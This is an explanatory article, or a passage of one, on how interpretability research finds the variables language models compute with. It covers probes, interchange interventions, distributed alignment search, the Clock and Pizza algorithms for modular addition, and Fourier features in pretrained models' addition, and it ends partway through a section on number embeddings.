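# Evidence that language models compute with variables humans would not choose

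## What it means for a model to compute with a variable

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It computes intermediate quantities to make its prediction, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find these quantities and explain how they lead to the output. Most searches start from quantities people already have names for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's own units of information need not have any natural human description, and that researchers have so far paid such units little attention. Arithmetic is a good place to look for them because the human method is well known and the answers are easy to check.

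A child adding 17 and 25 in columns starts with the units, where 7 + 5 = 12, so the child writes 2 and carries 1. The tens column then gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. A child who forgot the carry would write 32.

The sum 17 + 25 = 42 can also be computed using only remainders. Dividing 17 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 3, and dividing 25 by the same numbers leaves 1, 0 and 4. Adding these pair by pair, and subtracting the divisor whenever a sum reaches it, gives 0, 2 and 0. The only whole number below 105 (3 × 5 × 7) with those remainders is 42. Each of the three additions is done separately, with no carry between them. Each is like turning a dial with 3, 5 or 7 marks, and the number of marks is the dial's period. On a dial with period 5, the numbers 7, 12 and 17 all fall on the same mark.

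We can't tell from the answer 42 which of these routes a model took, so we have to look at its internal state.

### Where a variable could sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in some models, whole numbers, and it keeps a running vector for each token position, often several thousand numbers long. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so that after layer ℓ

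h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions, so information about the 17 can reach the position where the model produces its answer. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a non-linear function to it, multiplies a fixed direction by the result, and adds the product to the stream. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and other models with "gated" blocks, a neuron takes two weighted sums, applies the non-linear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other.

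The model's activations are the numbers that all these parts take on for a given prompt. An encoding is the pattern of activations a model uses to store a variable's value, and the same variable can have many encodings. For example, a model could store a number's remainder after dividing by 5 in five directions, with one active at a time, or as five evenly spaced points around a circle in a plane.

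The easiest way to look for a variable is with a probe, a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. For example, to find the remainder when n is divided by 5, one could fit one linear function of the residual stream to sin(2πn/5) and another to cos(2πn/5). *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists conclusions that people have drawn from successful probes, including claims about how the model performs its task. A successful probe is not enough to support those claims, because probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model causally uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established.

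A probe can detect a variable that the network does not use. For example, a network that adds 17 and 25 by remainders encodes both numbers fully in its activations, so a flexible enough probe could learn to report whether their units digits sum to ten or more. The probe would detect a carry even though no step in the network depends on one. As a partial safeguard, researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. This exposes probes that could learn anything, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the variable.

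### Swapping one value for another

Testing whether a language model uses a variable requires a causal model of its computation, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A quantity in the causal model is a causal variable if the causal model predicts how the output would change if that quantity had a different value. In schoolbook addition of two two-digit numbers, the variables are the four input digits, the carry and the digits of the answer. The carry is 1 when the units digits sum to ten or more, and the number of tens in the answer is the sum of the tens digits and the carry.

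*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the test with a second prompt, 30 + 47, whose carry is 0. If the schoolbook procedure is applied to 17 + 25 but uses the carry from 30 + 47, the result is 32. To make the same swap in the network, one runs it on 17 + 25 and overwrites the activations that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, that is some evidence that these activations function as the carry.

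A swap of this kind is called an interchange intervention. It is one form of activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's activations and observe how the output changes. Other forms use zeros, averages or noise as the replacement. The advantage of a swap is that the patched part only takes values that it has on some real prompt.

If the model instead computes with remainders, the predictions are quite different. Patching the sum's remainder for period 3 from 30 + 46 into 17 + 25 would change the remainders for periods 3, 5 and 7 to 1, 2 and 0, so the model should answer 7. That answer would support the remainder account, though anyone who expected a carry would dismiss it as the output of a broken model.

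One swap proves little, so researchers run many and count. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which network and causal model agree:

IIA = (number of pairs (b, c) in D for which N(b, Π ← c) = H(b, X ← c)) / (number of pairs in D)

Here b is the base prompt, c is the counterfactual prompt that supplies the patch, and D is the set of pairs (b, c). H(b, X ← c) is the causal model H's answer on b when the variable X is set to its value on c. N(b, Π ← c) is the network N's answer on b when Π, the activations that supposedly hold X, are set to their values on c. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that when b and c are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

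The score depends heavily on which pairs of problems are used. Two random addition problems have the same carry about half the time, and for those pairs the causal model predicts that swapping the carry will not change the answer. A patch that did nothing would therefore still score around 50% on random pairs, so Mueller and colleagues include pairs for which the swap must change the answer.

### Finding the right directions

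All this assumes that the researcher knows which activations to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which a search among single neurons fails. A network computes the logical AND of two inputs through two hidden units, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both. The output is the sum of the units less 1.8, and a positive output means "true". For the inputs 0 and 1, the units are −0.34 and 0.94. If the first unit's value is replaced with its value for the inputs 1 and 1, which is 0.60, the output becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false". The causal model gives "true" after the corresponding swap, because both its inputs are now 1. The network does represent both variables, but each lies along a direction that combines the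 two units, so if the researcher rotates the coordinates back by 20 degrees before swapping, the network and the causal model agree every time.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduces, finds such a rotation by training. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the patch as

h = h_o + R(R^T h_c − R^T h_o)

The vector h_o is the residual stream for the original prompt, h_c is the residual stream for the counterfactual prompt, and h is the vector the model uses for the rest of its computation. R is a matrix with d rows and k columns, where d is the number of entries in the residual stream vector and k is the dimension of the subspace, which the researcher chooses. Its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Its transpose, R^T, turns a full vector into k coordinates within the subspace. The bracket therefore contains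 the difference between the two prompts inside the subspace, and R maps that difference back to the full space, leaving everything outside the subspace unchanged. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only R, so that the patched model gives the output that the causal model predicts. For example, if the variable is the starting month, a patch from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

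DAS needs a causal model to start from, so it will not propose a variable that nobody thought of. A high score can also be misleading about which variable DAS has found. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved in 100% of swaps like a variable for "this word entails that one". But a further search split the subspace, with an IIA of up to 98%, into parts that held the identities of the two words, so the network had stored the words there rather than the relation between them. In another network, which compared pairs of objects, the same search scored near 50%, which is chance, so the relation does seem to have been the real variable there.

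DAS could also push IIA above chance in untrained, random networks whose hidden layers were far larger than their inputs, by searching through accidental structure. The problem grows when the mapping can be more complex than a rotation. Barez and colleagues describe a result showing that a complex enough mapping can match any network, even a random one, to the causal model of interest. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) observes that in DAS, a mapping with low loss counts as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The strength of that evidence depends on how tightly the mapping is restricted.

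A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not use a causal model. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original vector, ĥ is the rebuilt one, z lists the strengths of the dictionary entries, and λ is the weight of the penalty for using many entries at once. This objective contains no named variables. People name the entries afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them, so an SAE can in principle find a quantity that no one had in mind. However, many dictionaries may do about equally well on the objective. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a sparse and accurate reconstruction therefore does not show that the dictionary entries are the concepts researchers hoped to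 recover.

### Three departures from human practice

To say that a model "does it differently" can mean any of the following. The examples are invented.

- It uses a different variable: it adds 17 and 25 by remainders, and no quantity in it stands for a carry.
- It uses a familiar variable in an unfamiliar encoding: it works out the carry, but stores it as a quarter turn in a plane that cuts across 400 neurons.
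- It uses familiar variables in an unfamiliar algorithm: it has digits and a carry, but prepares both 3 and 4 as tens digits in advance and lets the carry pick one.

The distinction between a new variable and a new encoding of a familiar one is not always clear. A whole number below 105 and its remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7 determine each other, so one could say that the remainder model computes with ordinary numbers and only encodes them unusually. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows that one system can be described with different sets of variables that translate into each other without loss, depending on which interventions one takes as basic. Its example is a circuit with two pairs of binary inputs. One description has a variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair matches. An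 alternative description keeps the first variable but replaces the second with one for whether the two comparisons agree. Together, these two variables determine whether the second pair matches.

In practice, the useful test is whether each part can be changed separately and whether the rest of the network responds to each separately. If a patch on period 3 alone turns 42 into 7, and separate groups of neurons handle the periods, then it is reasonable to call the remainders variables in their own right. If only replacing the whole number has a sensible effect, "a number in an odd encoding" is the better description. A network could well fall somewhere in between. What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the person. Computer engineers have long used arithmetic by remainders because the separate sums can run in parallel.

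### The ladder of evidence

Evidence that a model computes with a given variable comes in four grades, and the weakest is visible structure. A researcher plots activations and sees, for example, the days of the week arranged in a circle. The plot may suggest an algorithm, but the model may add days somewhere else, using other variables. Feucht and colleagues open by asking, "Does structure in representations imply structure in computation?" and find that it largely did not in the model they studied.

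Decodability is stronger evidence than the impression of a pattern, because researchers can check a probe's accuracy on new prompts. Both kinds of evidence show only association, the lowest level of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which Joshi and colleagues apply to interpretability. The higher levels are intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (would B have been different in this case if A had been different?).

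The third grade of evidence is the causal effect of an intervention. Interventions include swaps and steering, in which a researcher adds to or overwrites activations along a chosen direction to change the model's behaviour. A successful intervention shows that these activations can drive the output under the conditions of the test. It does not show that the model has no other route to the same answer, or that a steering direction represents a single concept rather than a blend of several. Removing a component may leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally uses that component, because a backup pathway can compensate. When a search for a variable finds nothing, the variable may be absent, or it may be in another place or in an encoding that the method cannot detect.

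Writers often confuse these grades. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, in which verbs such as "encodes" have more than one meaning, rather than to unreliable results.

The strongest grade of evidence is an account of the weights or neurons that shows which neurons read which quantities, how they combine them, and which directions they write. Such an account explains how a variable gets its value, whereas a patch shows only what the value does afterwards. It should also predict the model's mistakes. These accounts can still be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes modular addition. Researchers published a detailed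 explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both and offered a broader framework covering both.

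## Modular addition by rotation in small transformers

Modular addition starts again from zero whenever a total reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. Clock hours have a modulus of 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. Several later accounts of arithmetic in language models build on this work.

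A small network trained on modular addition memorises its examples first and only much later starts to get new ones right, a delay that researchers call grokking. To explain the delay, Nanda and colleagues had to find out what such a network had learned by the end of training. Their network had one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 512 neurons and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. It read three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gave a score, or logit, to each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, and after roughly 10,000 passes through them its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

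A person adding 88 and 60 modulo 113 would get 148, see that this is too big, and subtract 113 to get 35. The method that Nanda and colleagues found has no such subtraction step.

### Adding by turning

Place each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers wind around the circle before they repeat, so the period is 113/k. The network's embedding, the table that gives each token its first vector, stores cos(wn) and sin(wn) for a few values of k. School trigonometry then gives the position of the sum:

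cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

To score a candidate answer c, the network compares this position with c's own:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can compute this last step as a weighted sum. The products in the first two lines are harder, because weighted sums alone cannot multiply one input by another.

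In 7 + 5 modulo 10, with k = 1, each number is 36° from the next, so 7 sits at 252° and 5 at 180°. Their angles add to 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2. Because 432° and 72° are the same position, no separate step is needed to subtract 10. The candidate 2 scores cos 0° = 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are only 36° away and score cos 36° ≈ 0.81.

With a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, and the network would need very large weights to separate them from the right answer. A higher frequency lowers the neighbours' scores but raises those of some other numbers. At k = 14, a neighbour scores 0.71, while a number 8 away scores 0.998 because eight steps make almost one full turn. But at k = 35, that same number scores −0.99. So the network adds up the cosines for several frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.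 The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a network needs few frequencies even for a large modulus. If the frequencies are random, the number needed to separate the correct answer from the others by a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In the networks they trained, on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically.

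### What the ablations establish

When Nanda and colleagues split the embedding into waves of different frequencies, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantial, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Periodic patterns like this are weak evidence of modular structure on their own. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that number embeddings can contain an arbitrarily strong wave of some period even when no linear probe can recover a number's remainder after division by that period. It cites Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from such patterns, which is a little harsh because they also altered the network and measured its loss, which rises as the network gives the right answer less probability.

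| Change to the network | Loss on the task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Delete all but the five frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, so the network did worse than guessing without the ten directions. Deleting the other frequencies lowered the loss, which suggests that they were mostly noise. Four more networks with different random starting weights behaved the same way, although each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

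These results are strong evidence about what the output depends on, but weaker evidence about how the network forms the products. Nanda and colleagues attributed much of this step to attention, which multiplies a weight by a value, and two of the four heads had roughly the right form. They described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons compute one from the other.

On a reasonable reading, this network computes a familiar quantity, the sum modulo 113, and stores it five times in an unfamiliar encoding. Because 113 is prime, each frequency puts the 113 numbers at 113 different points, so any one of the five circles would identify the sum if there were no noise. In the remainder example with 3, 5 and 7, by contrast, each dial gave only part of the information needed to identify the number. The network's algorithm is also unfamiliar, since it never checks whether the total has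 passed 112.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm and then found networks that didn't seem to use it. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention weights fixed at a constant, so that its attention layer could only add the embeddings of a and b. Both learned the task perfectly, and both represented the numbers as points on circles.

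The sum of two points on a circle, divided by two, is the midpoint between them:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

E_a and E_b are the positions of a and b. In the modulo 10 example, the midpoint of 7 (252°) and 5 (180°) lies in the direction 216°, at 0.81 of the radius. The pair 6 + 6, which has the same answer, has its midpoint at 216° on the rim. The pair 9 + 3 has its midpoint at 36°, on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs whose answer is 2 lie on this line through the centre. Doubling either 216° or 36° gives 72°, the position of 2. The answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza.

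Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons can produce an absolute value if each outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. This function is called ReLU, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle, and it is zero when they are opposite. Modulo 10, the pairs 8 + 3 and 7 + 2 both have their midpoint at the centre, so a single Pizza circle can't distinguish them, although their answers are 1 and 9. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still hard to distinguish.

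Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b, on a scale where 0 means that the distance accounts for all the variation. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. If the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, the responses should be identical. The responses were 99% similar with constant attention and 33% similar with ordinary attention.

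Their most direct test kept only one circle in the embedding and deleted the rest. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely at certain distances between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%, because the circles fail at different distances.

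Both networks had circular embeddings, so a circular embedding could not show which algorithm a network used, though it had seemed to be a sign of the Clock. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy passed their strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the paper leaves the algorithms of these networks for later work.

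### How the MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input to check that it doubles angles. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained how it does this in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). They studied a constant-attention transformer with 512 neurons, again modulo 59, and found that nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, φ, and adds most to the score of the answer at the angle 2φ. In the modulo 10 example, neurons tuned to 36° and 216° would both add most to the score of the answer 2.

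One neuron gives only a rough signal, because it responds to every midpoint within 90° of its direction. But the directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and the errors largely cancel when the network adds the neurons up. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral, with φ running from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ)] cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The real MLP approximates this area with a finite number of rectangles, one per neuron. For the network's four main frequencies, the average error was between 3% and 5%. Yip and colleagues also derived a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights alone. The limit was loose, at 48% to 70%, but a limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real about the weights. The explanation did not fit every network equally well. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had the same main frequency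 going into and coming out of every neuron.

In the same study, the Clock formula fitted this network's complete logits better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit), although the network had constant attention. This happened because most neurons also had a weaker second wave, at twice the main frequency. The second wave contributes a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which favours the right answer most when a and b are opposite, where the Pizza score vanishes. The two contributions together look like a Clock, so someone who examined only the outputs would have identified the wrong algorithm.

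### One algorithm or two?

The division into two algorithms now looks doubtful. McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the rule for identifying a number from its remainders. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on that group's circle, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The sets are approximate because the frequencies usually don't divide the modulus.

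Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reexamined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They analyzed the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together. A pure Clock should place each pair (a, b) on the rim of a circle according to its sum, but in both networks the pairs filled a disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers found much the same result in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the pure Clock does not occur naturally.

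Some differences remain. With trainable attention, a few neurons already respond to the angle of the sum, so attention does a little of the multiplying. Zhong and colleagues' measures still separate many networks of the two kinds, but not all. The best current interpretation is that the MLP does most of the computation in both, and that "Clock" and "Pizza" are the ends of a range. This changes the account of the middle step, which the 2023 ablations did not test closely. The circles, the final sum of cosines and the results of those ablations still hold.

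The Pizza algorithm isn't universal either. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fed the embeddings of a and b to an MLP side by side instead of adding them, the network kept both angles separate in its first layer and performed no worse on opposite numbers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) also used side-by-side inputs, modulo 31, and varied the rule that updates the weights during training. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same addition of angles, and none produced the Pizza version. The effective number of neurons involved in the computation ranged from 60% to 99% of the layer, so networks can run the same algorithm even when their individual neurons look quite different.

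The choice of frequencies seems to depend largely on the random starting weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed a simpler two-layer network and proved that the frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights wins. This would explain why Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies in each network, and it means there is no reason to expect a particular set to recur.

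### From toy networks to language models

All these networks are tiny and trained only on modular addition, where sums wrap around, unlike in ordinary addition. Fu and colleagues trained much larger transformers, with 300 million parameters, on ordinary sums up to 999 in which every number was a single token. The periodic patterns in the embeddings varied with the training method and the random seed, and probes for remainders stayed near chance. So training on addition does not by itself produce a usable set of circular representations.

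A pretrained language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with much else, and may have several ways to reach an answer. Results from toy networks are therefore only hypotheses about language models, and need separate tests there. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that the language model GPT-J uses a Clock, and cites Nanda and colleagues as its inspiration. The analogy holds only partly in Llama 3.1 8B. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), recounting work by Feucht and colleagues, says that the model uses one base-10 mechanism for both months and weekdays, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, instead of a clock of 12 for months and a clock of 7 for weekdays.

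## Fourier features in addition by pretrained models

A model that adds ordinary numbers using periodic features also needs a way to track their size, for example to tell 42 from 142. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how a pretrained language model does this. The main model studied was OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on 27,400 questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", in five wordings, with both numbers between 0 and 260. GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for each number up to 520, so every number and every answer was one token. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

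### From scores to waves

The model produces an answer by multiplying the final residual stream by an output matrix, W_U, which gives every token a logit. Since each layer adds its output to the stream, Zhou and colleagues could multiply a single layer's attention or MLP output by W_U to see which answers that output made more likely. They also multiplied the whole stream by W_U partway through the model, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, these early answers were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

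Some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the answer, while others raised the scores of numbers that were far apart but shared a remainder. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the attention output in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10.

A discrete Fourier transform separates the two patterns. It rewrites the logits L(0), L(1), …, L(520) as a sum of waves:

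L(n) = a_0 + Σ_k [a_k cos(2πkn/520) + b_k sin(2πkn/520)], with k from 1 to 260

Wave k has a period of 520/k, and a_k and b_k determine its height and where it peaks. Zhou and colleagues counted waves with k of 50 or more, which have periods of 10.4 or less, as high-frequency. Only a few of these were strong, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 completes two cycles every five numbers, so it has the same value at 3, 8 and 13, as does a wave of period 5. The MLP outputs also had strong low-frequency waves, but the attention outputs did not.

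A small calculation shows why a model would need both high- and low-frequency waves. Suppose the score of each candidate answer c to 15 + 93 is the sum of cos(2π(c − 108)/T) over T = 2, 5 and 10. The right answer scores 3, while 107 and 109 score only 0.12. But 98 and 118 also score 3, as does every other number ending in 8. Adding a wave of period 520 breaks the tie, though only weakly for nearby numbers. It puts 208 behind 108 by 0.65, but 118 by less than 0.01. The low-frequency waves therefore have to be strong, but they needn't peak exactly at 108. If they place the answer between 104 and 113, the high-frequency waves can identify it as 108, the only number in that range ending in 8.

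The same method would add 17 and 25 without a carry. It would combine an estimate that the sum is between 38 and 47 with a last digit of 2, and 42 is the only number that fits both.

### Removing the waves

To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out. For each output vector x, they found the closest vector y that contributes nothing to the number logits at the unwanted frequencies:

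minimise ‖x − y‖² subject to B F W_U y = 0

F turns logits into wave strengths, and B selects the waves to remove. The model's accuracy was 99.7% before filtering. The researchers then replaced x with y in every layer and measured accuracy again.

| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
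| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit the proposed roles. Removing low frequencies from the MLP outputs made the model miss by multiples of 10, so it still got the last digit right. Removing high frequencies from the attention outputs made it miss by less than 6. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave with period 2, the answers were correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. When they kept only the wave with period 520, more than 96% of the answers were wrong, but the answers clustered around the correct sum.

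Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly determine its remainders. The division is not strict. Removing high frequencies from the MLP outputs lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points by itself, but by 51 points when they have already been removed from the attention outputs. The MLP layers evidently supply some remainder information that the model can use when attention doesn't provide it. Attention also seems to carry a little information about size.

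These interventions are much better evidence than the spectra, but the filter applies only to what each layer contributes to the scores of possible answers. It doesn't show how neurons combine the waves for 15 and 93 into waves for 108, a step that Feucht and colleagues later traced in Llama 3.1 8B.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the variables are. The remainder on division by 10 is the last digit, which column addition uses too, so perhaps only its encoding is unfamiliar. Column addition has no step that estimates the size of the whole answer. A person might make such an estimate to check a result, but would not normally combine it with the last digit to get the result.

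### Borrowed embeddings

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL from random starting weights on the same questions. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and neither its embeddings nor its layer outputs had strong high-frequency waves. All of its answers to new questions were within 2 of the right one. One would expect such errors from a model that estimates size well but has no separate way to determine the last digit.

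GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% accuracy on addition when trained from scratch. When the researchers gave it fixed embeddings from the pretrained version and trained the other weights from random starting values, accuracy rose to 100% with each of five random seeds. The pretrained embeddings contain something that makes addition easier to learn. But they also group numbers by size, and the experiment did not vary the periodic features alone, so it does not show that those features caused the improvement.

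Building embeddings directly from sines and cosines comes closer to isolating the effect of periodic features. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with two entries per digit, and its model reached 99% accuracy on six-digit addition with 1/64 of the data that models with ordinary embeddings needed. The method also turns each number into a single token, which may explain part of the gain. The result shows that periodic features are useful for addition, but a pretrained model might still add in some other way.

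The 2024 study found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which it did not fine-tune but gave four worked examples. Of the mistakes these models made, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations are not public, the figure was 100%. The researchers took this as a hint that these models also use Fourier features. The hint is weak, because forgetting to carry from the units in column addition also gives an answer that is off by 10. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* provides more direct evidence for GPT-J, whose number representations it fitted with a helix.

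### Where the periods 2, 5 and 10 come from

If pretraining supplies the periodic features, something in ordinary text must produce them. Fu and colleagues looked for it by taking the Fourier transform of the embeddings themselves. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for N numbers starting at 0. Its component at frequency ν is

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ_n e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

The factor exp(−2πiνn) packs a cosine and a sine of frequency ν into one complex number. The power at period T is the total over all the waves that repeat every T numbers:

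Φ_T = ‖F_(1/T)‖² + ‖F_(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F_((T−1)/T)‖²

Every system examined had Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. Even counts of how often each number occurs in text had the same spikes.

People's preference for round numbers would be enough to produce Fourier features. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted 1.7 million numbers in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. The number 100 appeared 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, found that roundness strongly affects how often numbers occur in Dutch, English, German and French. Neither study was about language models.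 The connection to Fourier features is that a signal that peaks at 0, 10, 20 and so on, and is zero in between, is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2.

### Power without readable remainders

To use a remainder, later layers need to be able to read it from the embedding. Fu and colleagues' Theorem 1 relates this to the power Φ_T. Writing n mod T for the remainder of n on division by T, it has two parts:

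- **Power is necessary.** If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can recover n mod T better than chance.
- **Power is not sufficient.** For any T ≥ 2, C > 0 and ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C from which no linear classifier can recover n mod T with accuracy above 1/T + ε.

The proof groups the numbers by remainder and compares the groups' average embeddings. Φ_T/N is the mean squared distance of these averages from the overall average. If Φ_T is zero, the averages coincide, and a probe fitted by least squares or logistic regression cannot use the embeddings to tell the groups apart. The wording "no linear probe" is slightly too strong, since a threshold can partly separate the values −1, −1 and 2 from 0, 0 and 0, although both groups average 0. If Φ_T is large, the averages are far apart, but the groups may still overlap almost completely if each is widely scattered.

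The ordinary number line is an example. Let e(n) = n for the numbers 0 to 999, and let T = 10. The numbers ending in 0 average 495, those ending in 1 average 496, and so on up to 504, which makes Φ_10 equal to 8,250. But a linear classifier can only divide the line into at most ten stretches and predict one last digit for each. Any long stretch contains all ten last digits about equally often, so the classifier gets at most 10.9% right, compared with 10% for guessing. A non-linear function could still compute the last digit from e(n).

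The number line has power at period 10 but no spike there, because its power varies smoothly with period. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks can have spikes without readable remainders.

### The same spikes in different networks

Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They scored linear probes for n mod T with Cohen's kappa, which removes the benefit of guessing:

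κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0% is chance accuracy and 100% is perfect accuracy. At T = 10, for instance, a κ of 85% means the probe gets about 87% of remainders right.

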